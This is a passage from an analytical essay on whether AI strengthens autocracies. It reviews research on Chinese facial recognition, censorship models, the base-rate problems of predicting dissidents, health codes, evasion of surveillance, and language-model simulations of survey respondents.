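The firms gained as well. Beraja and colleagues classed a police contract as politically motivated if the prefecture had seen more unrest than usual in the previous quarter. Within two years of winning its first such contract, a firm had produced about ten more software products, an increase of 48.6 percent. Some were for shops and other commercial customers. Police contracts gave the firms money and access to reusable government data. Firms that had never won a contract did not seem to lose out.

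Beraja and colleagues conclude that autocracy and AI innovation can reinforce each other, but add in a footnote that they do not think China's stability comes mainly from AI, or that its AI industry comes mainly from repression.

### Identifying people without predicting their preferences

Facial recognition identifies people but does not predict what they want, so the study does not show that China's rulers know their citizens' opinions any better than Ceaușescu did, or that AI has solved the dictator's dilemma. It does suggest that rulers can do without much of this knowledge. In the ten-person example, detaining A was enough to stop the protest, and the police could use a camera to identify A after a first small protest. Evidence that AI predicts opinions badly should therefore not reassure citizens much. The police would need another method, though, to find someone like A who had never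 protested.

Sometimes people reveal their preferences themselves, so a government doesn't need to predict them. In 2004 Hugo Chávez's government in Venezuela obtained the names of several million voters who had petitioned to remove him, put them into a simple program called Maisanta, and distributed it to government offices. Xu cites research showing that the earnings of the people identified as opponents fell by 5 percent and their employment rate by 1.3 percentage points.

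### Exports, and the people who still do the work

Winning a politically motivated contract tripled the likelihood that a Chinese firm would start exporting, although Beraja and colleagues found only 176 export deals among 7,837 firms. *Digital Repression in Autocracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright, 2020) cites research that found Huawei's surveillance technology in more than a dozen authoritarian countries. It also cites reports that Israeli companies sold spying software to governments including those of Bahrain, Kazakhstan and Nicaragua. A government without a large secret police can buy the equipment and train a small group of officials to use it, sometimes at seminars run by China.

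Digital surveillance still depends on people to visit homes. Dalia Parete of the China Media Project, introducing an interview with the political scientist Minxin Pei, describes a Chinese system that combines technology with grassroots mobilization. Many of the people involved are grid workers, who each watch the households in a small area and mediate disputes. These workers may prefer to stay home or to report that all is well.

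Chinese cities now monitor their grid workers too. The Population Studies and Training Center's *Preventing Collective Action Through Digital Surveillance* (2026) summarizes a study by the sociologist Han Zhang of 51,611 government purchase contracts. Grid workers must carry phones that track their movements, and must upload live photographs to prove they are on patrol. Cities that monitored them this way had fewer protests, though those cities may also have been tightening control in other ways. The finding fits the history of OGAS, the Soviet computer network, in which lower officials had good reason not to want the centre to see what they were doing. The technology takes power from grid workers as well as from the residents they watch, because a worker can no longer quietly decide to leave someone alone.

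### Attempts to detect and forecast dissent

The best-documented systems for catching dissidents early use little sophisticated prediction. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compared six government and police systems using investigations, leaked screenshots and official documents. One is the Integrated Joint Operations Platform in Xinjiang, which combines location, medical, electricity and phone records on the Uyghur minority. Officials can also enter religious acts such as donating to a mosque. The cameras that feed the platform use advanced image recognition. However, simple rules rather than machine-learned predictions determine whom the police detain, and a government willing to detain many harmless people has little need for accuracy.

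Moscow authorities presented Sfera, a facial recognition system in the metro, as a modern way to pay fares. By 2022 the police had used it to detain 141 people for protesting. Residents who had protested before also reported that police arrested them ahead of major holidays, before any protest had begun. This preventive repression relies on a very simple prediction, that people who have protested before may do so again.

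Newer plans are more ambitious. In February 2025 OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts that used ChatGPT to debug code and write sales material for a tool that would search foreign social media for posts about protests against China. In October 2025 it reported that an account apparently linked to a Chinese government body had asked for help planning a system that would compare travel bookings with police records to warn of "high-risk" Uyghurs. Neither report shows that the system worked.

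In all these cases, officials start from something a person has said or done, or from the group the person belongs to. None of the systems estimates the private opinions of people who have given no sign of them, which would be necessary to make Amodei's list of everyone who disagrees with the government.

Everyday police work in China also seems to depend more on tracking people than on reading their opinions. Chen and Zhan (2025), in *When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance?*, interviewed police in a southern Chinese city in 2022. Officers needed provincial approval to see messages on WeChat, the dominant messaging app, but only city approval to see phone locations. They preferred the location data, which they found convenient and accurate.

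Similar tools exist in democracies. One example from Sania and colleagues is the American company Flock Safety, whose licence plate cameras operate in more than 6,000 cities. Businesses and homeowners' associations own much of the data, so ownership is dispersed, but federal agencies have used informal sharing agreements to get around state laws. Amsterdam officials scrapped a system for detecting welfare fraud after audits found that it was biased. But Russia's 2022 law on biometric data exempts the police and intelligence services, so nobody has the power to make a similar decision about Sfera.

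### How people react to being watched

Surveillance can prevent protest without arrests if people know about it and change their behaviour. Chinese authorities make little effort to hide their cameras. According to *Under Watchful Eyes* (Guo 2024), the cameras are common at busy intersections, and signs point them out.

David Karpa (2026), in *Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies*, measured one such change in an online survey of 5,025 people in Kazakhstan in November 2023. He randomly assigned them to three groups. One read that the government might be able to see what they did online, another read that encryption protected their answers, and the third read only the standard instructions. He then asked everyone whether protesting for political change, helping Russia avoid sanctions, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine were justified, and let them choose "prefer not to answer".

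The reminder of surveillance increased refusals by an average of 3.3 percentage points, from about 30 percent. Most of the effect came from the question about protest. The reminder had no effect on refusals to answer a question about working long hours, which is not politically sensitive. It raised refusals by 6.1 points among people who followed foreign news, compared with 0.9 among the rest. People who followed foreign news were generally more willing to answer, so they may have had more answers left to withhold.

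The effect of real surveillance on what people say could be much larger than 3.3 points. One sentence in a survey is a weaker reminder of being watched than an arrest in the neighbourhood, and everyone in the study already lived under surveillance. In 2019 the government had briefly required people to install a certificate that let it decrypt their internet traffic. The most frightened people may also not have answered the survey.

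The promise of encryption made no difference. Karpa suggests that people react more to losing privacy than to gaining it. They may also have doubted the promise, with some historical reason. Nautilus describes how Mao invited criticism of his government in the Hundred Flowers campaign, then sent hundreds of thousands of the critics to labour camps or their deaths. The magazine also describes a mathematical model in which more surveillance leads to more self-censorship, but a population willing to risk punishment can keep dissenting for longer, and its rulers often struggle to suppress the dissent fully.

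Surveillance can also anger people, as secret police officers did in Polish towns, but the evidence on digital surveillance so far is more about opinions than actions. Chen and Zhan surveyed 2,133 Chinese internet users, mostly under 40, in the spring of 2023. They rated four kinds of surveillance from 1 (strongly oppose) to 4 (strongly support). The table gives approximate averages for all participants, and the last column shows how much lower the ratings were among people who had also read that the state monitors everyone and uses the data against critics.

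| Kind of surveillance | Average support | Change after reading about control and repression |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras in public places | 3.35 | −0.12 |
| Cameras in residential areas | 3.30 | −0.14 |
| Tracking phone locations | 2.7 | −0.27 |
| Analysing messages, likes, searches and purchases | 2.2 | −0.22 |

People mostly accepted cameras but mostly opposed analysis of what they do on their phones. A government would need phone data to predict the preferences of people who never protest. If these attitudes limit what the state does, they limit its use of preference prediction more than its use of facial recognition. But Chinese citizens cannot vote on either, and a low rating in an anonymous survey does not mean that anyone would resist. Some participants may also have hidden their opposition, which would make every kind of surveillance look more popular than it is.

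Surveillance could help citizens more directly, because it lets the government hear them. Gaétan Nandong's *State surveillance and collective dissent* uses a mathematical model of a government that must decide whether to repress without knowing how good or bad its citizens consider their situation. Through surveillance, the government learns about both dissidents and that situation. Citizens expect a better-informed government to repress more, so surveillance can frighten them into silence. But when they also share public information, surveillance can help them coordinate and give them a reason to speak up, to draw the government's attention to a problem.

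In the park example, residents who knew that officials read the local forum might all post about the sale in the same week, without ever meeting. Officials would then find it harder to tell how angry each resident was. In Nandong's model, such coordination distorts what the government learns and lowers the expected level of repression. This depends on the government responding to what it learns with something other than arrests. That is plausible for complaints about a park or a corrupt mayor, which Chinese authorities have often tolerated online, but much less so for demands to remove the Communist Party. How well the technology works also depends on what people expect the government to do with it, so a feared regime with mediocre software may get much of the benefit of better software.

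### Whether the effects last

Starting in 2017, five years after the last wave of cameras, Xu's pilot counties no longer detained more people than other counties. The system may have succeeded because police had already arrested most of the dissidents they could find, or it may have been failing because citizens had learned to avoid detection. Xu's data cannot distinguish between these explanations. Beraja and colleagues measured unrest each quarter for seven years. Their data can show that facial recognition reduced protests, but not that it made the regime last longer.

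Frantz and colleagues compared countries from 2001 to 2017. Their index combines expert ratings of how much each government censors, monitors and shuts down social media and the internet, so it covers much more than AI. When a dictatorship's score rose by one point, slightly more than a typical difference, the chance of at least one protest the next year fell by 4 to 6 percentage points, from an average of 58 percent. Torture and political killings also increased when scores rose, which counts against the idea that digital control replaces violence. But the same kind of expert rated both digital control and violence, and they might have judged everything more harshly in a bad year.

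The link with survival is weaker. Dictatorships in the sample had about a 3.7 percent chance of collapsing in a given year, and regimes that scored one point higher on the index were about 1.3 percentage points less likely to collapse. If digital repression caused that difference and the effect stayed constant, one more point would raise a regime's chance of lasting 20 years from 47 to 62 percent. But the result was not statistically significant with other methods, and when a regime increased its digital repression, its risk of collapse did not measurably change. The data include only 41 collapses, so the analysis could easily miss a moderate effect. The link may also arise because regimes that are secure for other reasons are able to carry out more digital repression.

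Some heavily repressive regimes fell. Tunisia's government before the 2011 revolution had the third-highest average repression score among the dictatorships in the sample, above China's. Sudan and Bangladesh also scored high, and mass protests led to the fall of Sudan's ruler in 2019 and Bangladesh's in 2024, both after the data end.

China's surveillance did not prevent the protests of November 2022, when people in many cities held up blank sheets of paper to oppose Covid restrictions after a deadly fire in Ürümqi. The police later used phone data to find participants, and the movement did not return. But the government also dropped most of the restrictions within weeks, partly because the virus was spreading too fast to contain. That removed the main reason to protest, so the end of the protests is not good evidence of how well the surveillance worked.

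Kazakhstan had monitored the internet for years before January 2022, when protests over corruption and inequality spread on a scale the country had never seen. The government used force to stay in power, and thousands of people were arrested and hundreds died. Almost two years later, 32 percent of Karpa's comparison group still said protesting for political change was justified.

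## Why prediction can fail a ruler: censored data, rare dissent and evasion

Surveillance did not prevent the 2022 protests in China and Kazakhstan, possibly in part because the software learns mostly from people who know the government may be watching. In *Spirals of Delusion* (2022), the political scientists Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace argued that AI may mislead autocrats by creating "a false appearance of consensus" and hiding social divisions until it is too late. Farrell was partly answering the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who had suggested in 2018 that AI could turn dictatorships' concentration of information into an advantage.

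Farrell and colleagues describe machine learning as a loop. Facebook predicts what a user will click on, records whether she does, and corrects its model. A government that predicts dissent gets less reliable corrections. Suppose two districts have the same number of angry residents, but last year the police happened to record 60 incidents in one and 40 in the other. A program trained on these records sends extra patrols to the first district. The extra officers notice more incidents there, next year's records show 70 and 30, and the forecast appears to have been right.

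In a democracy, journalists, courts and academics sometimes expose such loops. Few people in an autocracy can safely do so, and officials often alter figures that affect their careers. In a 2023 blog post, *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*, Farrell called the essay's arguments plausible but unproven, and said a graduate student had since tested a similar one.

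### A censor trained on censored posts

The student was Eddie Yang, now a political scientist at Purdue University. In *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, he asks whether a government's repression makes AI less effective at helping it repress people. He scored the political sensitivity of 10 million Weibo posts using a model from a Chinese social media company, which he does not name. This let him approximate the software that Chinese censors use and examine how its accuracy changes as its training data becomes more heavily censored.

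Accuracy fell as repression rose. The drop was larger during political crises, when people reveal their true preferences, according to the abstract of a 2023 talk by Yang. Training on more posts from the same censored source brought almost no improvement, but training on Chinese-language Twitter posts about similar subjects improved accuracy significantly.

An invented example may explain why more of the same data helped so little. Suppose a million posts contain 2,000 complaints about local officials in a loosely censored year and 20 in a strictly censored one. Ten million posts from the strict year would contain about 200 complaints, but these would still come from the few people bold or careless enough to post them, or whose wording the censors had missed. When a crisis prompts thousands of ordinary people to complain in their own words, the program will have been trained on almost nothing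 similar. The *Literary Digest*'s huge 1936 poll had the same problem.

The experiment has two limitations. Yang's measure of sensitivity came from a company's censorship model, which may itself miss some sensitive content. He also tested how well software recognizes sensitive posts, not how well it estimates the number of unhappy people.

Censorship affects encyclopedias as well as social media posts. In *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*, Yang and Roberts (2021) trained programs on the censored Baidu Baike and on the Chinese Wikipedia, which China blocks. The programs represented each word by numbers that reflect which other words appear near it. Those trained on Baidu Baike associated quite different adjectives with concepts such as democracy and collective action than those trained on Wikipedia. Baidu Baike has more than 27 million entries and the Chinese Wikipedia about 1.3 million,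 according to Yang's *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI* (2024), so a developer who collects all the encyclopedia text available in Chinese will mostly collect censored text.

### Posts from freer countries

The Twitter result weakens the claim that repression deprives the censor of information, because a government can collect posts from countries it does not control. Farrell concludes that autocracies depend on freer societies for accurate information. Mises had made the same point about planners who relied on old capitalist prices. Like those prices, foreign posts go out of date, because slang inside the country changes.

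Foreign posts help a censor more than they help a ruler who wants to know how popular he is. They give the censor examples of criticism of the government, but they contain little evidence of how common that criticism is at home, because the people who write them have either left the country or found a way around its internet controls.

The remedy is incomplete even for censorship. In *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (2026), the exiled Hong Kong politician Nathan Law writes that the coded language used on Weibo and WeChat often differs from political discussion on Western platforms. Foreign workers hired to write or label sensitive posts may not understand it. Law advises Chinese critics on Western platforms to write as plainly as possible, so that censors do not learn code words from their posts.

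A ruler also has sources of information that Yang's experiment leaves out. Farrell mentions that autocracies quietly run opinion polls that only officials may read, and set up petition systems to hear complaints. Another reader of his post objected that the Communist Party has governed China since 1949 with reports from local officials and informants, and may not need anything better. The party has clearly survived so far despite poor information.

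### Censorship in 2026

Law opposes the Chinese government, but he gives a good example of how effective its censorship has become. In September 2025, microphones at a military parade picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin talking about organ transplants and living to 150. Discussion of the subject rose sharply on Chinese platforms before censors suppressed it. One WeChat user reported that a private joke he sent to a colleague about Xi and immortality vanished from his phone and never reached the colleague.

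The censors needed time to react, however, and human reviewers still make the final decision in ambiguous cases. The blank sheets of paper that protesters held up in November 2022 had no text for a filter to detect. A new slogan or symbol may escape the censors for only a few hours or days. That can be long enough for a protest on one evening, but an opposition group that needs years to build support cannot keep relying on new symbols.

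Better language models should shrink this gap. Yang studied a censor that lacked examples of dissent, whereas a model trained on much of the internet has been trained on a great deal of criticism of the Chinese government, and can sometimes interpret a pun that nobody has labelled for it. Censorship has not prevented Chinese companies from building such models. ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* (2026) cites DeepSeek and others as competitive on the world market.

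A government can still spoil a good model by training it to agree with official views. In an experiment that Fortune (2026) described, researchers took Meta's open-weight Llama 2 13B, whose training data had included very little Chinese state media, and trained it further on 6,400 state-scripted news items. Nearly 80 percent of the time, its answers were friendlier to Beijing than the original model's. After 64,000 items, its answers described China as democratic, while the original model's described it as an autocracy.

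In another test, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba said a photograph of a protest about human rights in Xinjiang showed people holding signs with "incorrect statements", according to Global Issues' *The State Is Using Generative AI to Engineer Reality Through Informational Gaslighting* (2026). An official who used that model to summarize protest photographs would mostly read his own government's opinions, much as Farrell and colleagues feared.

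The police do not have to use the same models as the public, though. Some of the censorship is in the application rather than the model. Jennifer Pan, a political scientist at Stanford, told Rory Truex in *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?* that she once asked DeepSeek about visiting the Great Wall. When Mao Zedong came up, the whole conversation, including the ticket information, disappeared. A ministry could run the model without that filter. It could also download a foreign open-weight model, as the Llama researchers did before retraining theirs.

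Foreign and better models thus solve much of the problem of recognizing dissent in text. They may also help with languages in which the police have few examples. *The Party's AI* (2025), a report by the Australian research institute ASPI, covers the use of language models to monitor public opinion in the languages of China's ethnic minorities. But in *AI and The Ethnic Unity Law* (2026), Lopez and Ottinger warn against assuming that such systems are ready to enforce China's new law on ethnic unity, which requires schools to teach mainly in Mandarin. Even the best models cannot read opinions that people never write down.

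### Ten real threats among a million people

In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (2026), Jason Anastasopoulos and Jie Lian argue that even with good data, police trying to predict which citizens will organize opposition face a "calibration dilemma". Any program that scores people for risk needs a threshold above which the police act. A low threshold produces many false positives, which waste officers' time and create resentment, while a high one misses real opponents.

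The problem is worse when the base rate is low. Anastasopoulos and Lian imagine a system that scans a million people, of whom ten are real threats, with 99 percent accuracy. If this means that it flags 99 percent of threats and clears 99 percent of everyone else, the result is:

real threats flagged = 10 × 0.99 ≈ 10

harmless people flagged = 999,990 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000

Only about one flagged person in a thousand is a real threat. If the system cleared everybody, it would make ten mistakes instead of 10,000.

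Anastasopoulos and Lian conclude that no amount of computing power can change this arithmetic. That is true of a single test with a fixed error rate, but the police can test the flagged people again. In terms of odds:

odds after a positive test = odds before × (share of threats flagged ÷ share of harmless people flagged)

Before any test, the odds that a given person is a threat are about 1 to 100,000. Each positive result multiplies them by 0.99 / 0.01 = 99. The odds are about 1 to 1,000 after one, 1 to 10 after two, and 10 to 1 after three.

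This works only if the second test makes its mistakes independently of the first. A human rights lawyer exchanges messages with dissidents, travels to places where protests happen and reads foreign news. Separate programs that monitor her messages, her phone's location and her reading may all flag her, although she has no plans to organize anything. The last column of the table assumes that 1,000 of the million people are like her and are flagged by every test, while each test still flags 1 percent of harmless people overall.

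| Positive tests required | Real threats still flagged | Harmless people flagged, independent tests | Harmless people flagged, 1,000 fail every test |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 9.9 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Two | 9.8 | 100 | 1,081 |
| Three | 9.7 | 1 | 1,001 |

With independent tests, the base-rate problem disappears after three rounds. With correlated tests, it shrinks by a factor of ten and then stops shrinking, so the police would have to detain about 100 harmless people for every threat. Nobody has published the correlation between real surveillance tests, so nobody knows which column is closer to the truth. A better model helps if it extracts new evidence from a person's records, but not if it makes the same mistakes about lawyers.

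Anastasopoulos and Lian also argue that people must check the alerts, which creates a bottleneck. Its size depends on how often the system runs. If an officer needs an hour for each alert and works 1,800 hours a year, checking 10,000 alerts in a city of a million would take between five and six officers a full year, which the city could afford. At the same rate, one scan of China's 1.4 billion people would occupy about 7,800 officers for a year, but weekly scans that flagged different people each time would need about 400,000. An AI system that could read the flagged people's records and discard most of the obvious mistakes would remove much of this work.

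### What a false alarm costs

How much false alarms matter also depends on what the police do to the people they flag. Suppose acting against one person costs the ruler c in money, time and resentment, and stopping a real threat saves him L. If p is the chance that a flagged person is a threat, he gains by acting when:

p > c / L

In the example, p is about 0.1 percent after one positive test and 9 percent after two independent ones. If stopping a threat is worth 100 times the cost of a detention, c / L is 1 percent, and the ruler should wait for the second test. If the police only block a train ticket, the cost may be low enough that the ruler gains by acting after the first test, even though 999 of every 1,000 people stopped had no intention of causing trouble.

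No software can therefore remove the trade-off between missing opponents and wrongly flagging loyal citizens, but a more accurate system lets a ruler catch more opponents without flagging more loyal citizens. No police state has needed to be perfect, so better prediction can help a ruler even though Anastasopoulos and Lian are right that the perfect police state is "mathematically out of reach".

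Pan told Truex that Chinese officials accept many false positives, including mass internment, to avoid any false negatives. She doubts that this provokes much resistance when it affects a small share of the population and most people notice only a drop in street crime. Her colleague Molly Roberts, who also studies Chinese censorship, added that a more accurate system might cause less anger and so strengthen surveillance.

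Deleting posts burdens a government even less. Losing the Great Wall tickets hurt Pan and perhaps slightly hurt DeepSeek, but it didn't hurt the government, whose rules the company was trying to satisfy. The calibration dilemma is therefore weakest in censorship and strongest where the police take away people's freedom.

### China's health codes

Anastasopoulos and Lian's main case is China's health code system during the Covid pandemic. Software used information about each person to assign a green, yellow or red code, which could determine whether they were allowed to travel, enter public places or leave home. Some people got red codes and had to quarantine without a clear explanation or a workable way to appeal. One Chinese report from March 2020 blamed errors in location data from the phone company China Mobile.

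Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that these mistakes built up resentment that helped cause the protests of November 2022, after which the government abruptly loosened the rules. They call this cycle of tightening and sudden loosening "threshold whiplash".

The case only partly fits their theory. A health code estimated a person's risk of infection, not their political opinions. Many protesters were angry about lockdowns, which confined whole neighbourhoods regardless of residents' code colours, so a more accurate code would have removed only some of the anger. The loosening was also limited to public health, since the police kept pursuing the protesters.

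The case does support Pan's point that the number of people affected matters. Zero-Covid disrupted life for much of the population, and people could see that others were in the same position. A system that harassed one person in a hundred might never provoke such a protest.

The best-known abuse of the health codes involved no prediction. In 2022 several rural banks in Henan province froze customers' deposits, and depositors planned to protest in the provincial capital, Zhengzhou. Local officials turned the depositors' health codes red to keep them away. The city's disciplinary commission found that officials had done this to 1,317 people, and it punished five of the officials. The officials had the depositors' names and did not need to estimate their intentions. Anastasopoulos and Lian themselves say that AI is much better at confirming the identity of someone the state already suspects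 than at finding suspects among millions.

The incident did some damage to the government. People across China learned that a red code might have nothing to do with their health, which made even correct red codes less believable.

### Officials who adjust the numbers

The Henan officials entered false data to protect themselves, and central governments have long faced this problem. Soviet factory managers hid spare capacity, and local officials in China have similar reasons to mislead Beijing because their superiors judge them partly on whether they prevent protests and petitions. Anastasopoulos and Lian expect officials to suppress alerts and leave incidents unreported if the centre rewards stability, and to exaggerate threats if it demands vigilance. Companies that sell surveillance software add to the problem when they overstate how reliable it is.

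Numbers from a computer may be more misleading than an official's written report, because they look objective. A leader may discount a governor's report that the province is calm but trust a risk score that the governor's staff helped to produce.

Roberts, on the other hand, sees automation as a possible way around dishonest subordinates, since a machine has no career to protect. A direct feed from cameras and phones is also harder to falsify than a monthly report. The phone checks on China's grid workers and Beijing's use of complaints on Weibo are some evidence that this approach can work.

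Automated surveillance moves the opportunity for manipulation without removing it, because someone local still decides where the cameras go, which incidents to label as political and what happens to an alert. China's central government has tried to supervise some of these choices. Since March 2022, its internet regulator has required major platforms to register algorithms that could influence public opinion or mobilize people, and to update the filing when the system changes. Regulators can then see how a company says it has set up its software, but the filing may not match what the software does.

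Better models alone do little about this limit, because the data is distorted before it reaches the model. Foreign models have the same weakness. A central government benefits from a source of information that does not pass through the people it is judging, and it can build one without any advance in AI.

### Phones left at home

Data on behavior may seem to solve the problem of censored speech, since people are less careful about where they walk than about what they write. China already analyses behavior. Law reports that leaked documents about the surveillance systems China exports describe software that scores internet users' behavior and flags suspicious users. Human analysts then review the alerts and adjust the system's sensitivity.

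To predict who will organize dissent, a program needs data on people's past behavior and reliable labels showing which of them were organizers, and few such labels exist. The police may know whom they arrested and can train a program to find others who behave similarly, but it will predict whom the police would have suspected. It will miss the kinds of organizers they have always overlooked, and police records won't show that it is missing them.

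People also change their behavior once they know what the police look for. Anastasopoulos and Lian connect this to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being useful once people are judged by it. Protesters in Hong Kong used umbrellas, masks and laser pointers against cameras, and activists in Moscow tried face paint. If four of the ten threats in the example leave their phones at home and meet in person, a system that relies on phone data will find at most six of the ten, however many tests it runs.

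Evasion works best when harmless people do the same thing. In a city where nearly everyone carries a phone, leaving it at home may look suspicious. On a recent trip to China, by contrast, Pan estimated that 90 percent of the women she saw wore sun masks that covered most of their faces. She thinks most wore them out of vanity, but someone hiding from cameras could go unnoticed among them.

An organizer who gives up a phone to avoid surveillance can reach far fewer people, and VK appears to have helped Russian protesters because so many of them were on it. In Dragu and Lupu's terms, surveillance that fails to find an opponent may still make organizing harder. Evasion protects a small group of friends better than a movement that has to recruit strangers.

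Anastasopoulos and Lian think that much of the power of surveillance comes from people's belief that it detects everything. They call this the "panopticon bluff", after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison where inmates never know whether a guard is watching. When people see surveillance fail, as in Henan, they may lose their fear. This is plausible, but the fear may return if the police then arrest a few of them.

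After the 2022 protests, Iran's government installed AI cameras to catch women who broke the dress code, but many women kept breaking it. In January 2026, millions of people protested across all 31 provinces. The government's cameras and predictions had failed to prevent this, but it stayed in power because its soldiers obeyed orders to fire on the crowds. More than thirty thousand people may have died.

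### The average mood of a city

A ruler who only wants to know how a city feels avoids the rare-event problem, because discontent is much more common than organized opposition. Suppose 40 percent of residents are unhappy, and a program classifies each resident's posts with the same 99 percent accuracy. It will label this share of them unhappy:

0.4 × 0.99 + 0.6 × 0.01 = 40.2 percent

The errors in the two directions nearly cancel out. Even a program with 80 percent accuracy would report 44 percent, and an analyst who knew its error rates could correct that to 40. The same method applied to the ten threats would estimate that 1 percent of people are dangerous, about a thousand times too many.

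Censorship is more damaging here because it pushes the errors in one direction. If half of the unhappy residents post only praise, the program that is 99 percent accurate will report that 20.6 percent of residents are unhappy instead of 40.2 percent. The posts will contain no sign of the mistake, and collecting ten times as many will not correct it. Preference falsification interferes most with estimates of groups, while the rarity of dissent interferes most with the search for individual dissenters, and fixing one problem does not fix the other.

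A biased estimate can still be useful for spotting changes. If discontent rises to 50 percent and half of the unhappy residents still hide it, the program's figure rises to 25.5 percent, so officials can see that something is wrong. This fails if fear also increases, because more people hide their discontent and the figure may stay flat or fall. It may also fail in a crisis because, as Yang found, people start to say things the program has not encountered before.

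Governments are already trying to forecast unrest for whole places. Jessie Yeung's CNN article *China's censorship and surveillance were already intense. AI is turbocharging those systems* cites an ASPI report saying that China uses AI to predict public demonstrations. Such a forecast can be made without a list of names, and officials can respond by sending more police to the city or giving its residents some of what they want.

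## Language models that stand in for people, 2022 to 2026

Software that reads posts and phone records has little data on someone who posts nothing and leaves the phone at home. A language model can still produce an answer for that person, because it has learned from other people's writing how someone of that age, occupation and party tends to answer. Since 2022 researchers have compared such answers with those of real people. The models are much better at estimating a group's overall answers than at predicting how its members' answers differ.

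### How a model answers as someone else

A language model learns to predict the next word from the words before it. If a prompt begins with a description of a person, the predictions shift toward what people who fit the description tend to write.

The cheapest method is a demographic prompt, which might describe a 68-year-old retired nurse who lives near the park and then ask whether she supports the sale. Repeating this for every type of resident in the census produces a simulated poll. Adding a real person's own words, such as an interview transcript or her answers to earlier surveys, turns the model into her digital twin.

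Fine-tuning trains the model further on many people's past answers until it predicts them better. Somebody has to collect those answers first, whereas a demographic prompt needs only census data.

### The first simulated surveys

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) ran one of the first tests in *Out of One, Many*, using OpenAI's GPT-3. They turned the race, age, party and other traits of each participant in a long-running American election survey into a short self-description, and GPT-3 completed a sentence about how that person had voted. Text on the internet over-represents some groups, so they used a representative survey to correct for this, a method they called "silicon sampling".

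GPT-3's guesses correlated with people's reported votes at 0.90 or more for the presidential elections of 2012, 2016 and 2020, although its training text ended in 2019. Party loyalty explains much of this, since guessing that people vote for their own party would also have done well. GPT-3 did much worse for people who leaned toward neither party, whose votes a campaign would most like to predict.

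Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, had ChatGPT adopt personas and rate how warmly they felt toward social and political groups. The average ratings were close to those in a real survey, but the simulated people differed too little from one another, and the same prompt gave noticeably different results three months later. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) warns that the choices researchers make in setting up such simulations give them a lot of room to influence the results. For example, an aide could try ten prompts and show the mayor only the most flattering poll, without falsifying any answers.

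### Interviews with 1,052 Americans

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024, revised November 2026) tested whether a model does better with more information about each person. An AI interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. The participants also filled in questionnaires and played games for real money, and repeated both two weeks later.

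In the revised version, Claude Opus 5.5 predicted how each participant would answer 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a standard survey of American attitudes. The prompt never included the participant's answers to the questions being predicted.

| Source of the prediction | Share of answers correct |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| Most common answer among all participants | 59.3% |
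| Claude with demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Claude with the interview | 69.4% |
| Claude with the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| Open-weight model fine-tuned on other participants' data and answers | 75.2% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

The first version, from 2024, became known for a figure of 85 percent, adjusted for how consistently people repeat their own answers. The best prompted twins now reach 72.8 / 79.5, or 92 percent, on that measure. However, giving everybody the most common answer would score 75 percent without any information about individuals. A stricter measure starts from that common answer and asks how much of the remaining distance to a person's own consistency a twin covers:

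(72.8 − 59.3) / (79.5 − 59.3) = 67 percent

Demographic facts get only 5 percent of the way to predicting an individual's preferences. A simulated poll based on demographic categories therefore contains almost no information about how one retired nurse differs from another.

Information from the interview mattered more than the person's way of speaking, since a bullet-point summary of the transcript worked nearly as well as the full transcript. The interviews directly answered about one in ten survey questions and gave the model a basis for inferring answers to about another four in ten. When Park and colleagues randomly removed 80 percent of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 percent.

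In the games for money, the twins' errors were about as large as if they had predicted the average choice for everyone, and adding interviews did not help. This agrees with Ellis and Huang's finding that people's choices predict their next choices better than their own descriptions do. Three of the researchers co-founded Simile, which sells simulations of people, but only after they had designed the study and collected the data.

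### Nineteen tests at Columbia

The General Social Survey asks the kind of questions that people have answered for decades. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tested digital twins on newer questions. A team of 23 researchers, most of them at Columbia University, designed 19 studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether a person would share a certain article or apply for a certain job. They recruited people who had already answered more than 500 questions about themselves and gave those answers to GPT-4.1 to create the twins.

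Accuracy was 1 minus the average error, measured as a share of the answer scale. If a person chose 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the model predicted 6, the score was 0.83. Random answers scored 0.629 on average. The model scored 0.734 with no information about the person, 0.746 with 14 demographic facts, and 0.748 with everything the person had told the researchers. The difference between the last two could easily be due to chance.

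The correlation between people and their twins was low, at 0.20, but demographic facts alone produced only 0.15. Newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did not solve the problem.

Peng and colleagues explain how personal data can raise the correlation without raising the accuracy. Suppose two people with the same demographic profile rate a feeling at 2 and 4. A demographic model predicts 3 for both, so it is off by one point for each person. A twin that predicts 3 and 5 is also off by one point for each, but it ranks them correctly.

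The studies probably disagree about the value of personal data because Park's twins mainly had to complete a questionnaire similar to ones the participants had already filled in, while the Columbia twins faced new situations. Park's twins did badly in the money games, which were closer to the Columbia tests. Estimating how someone feels about religion is more like completing a familiar questionnaire, while estimating whether she would march against the sale of a park is more like predicting her response to a new situation.

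### Why the average can be right when the individuals are wrong

Training chatbots to follow instructions tends to make them give the most likely answer every time. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) demonstrates this with a question that had two possible answers. Researchers asked a model for one person's answer 200 times, and it gave the same one every time, though it correctly predicted a split of 70 percent to 30 when asked how a population would divide.

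If the analyst simulates residents one by one, a 70 percent majority against the sale can therefore look unanimous. The analyst can correct the city's figure by asking the model for the split instead, but the split does not show which residents are in the 30 percent.

Language models can also get group averages wrong. In the Columbia tests, the twins' average answer missed the human average by about a third of a standard deviation, roughly as accurate as the average answer of about ten randomly chosen people. Verasight's simulated polls did best on often-polled subjects, probably because the model's training text contains poll results on them.

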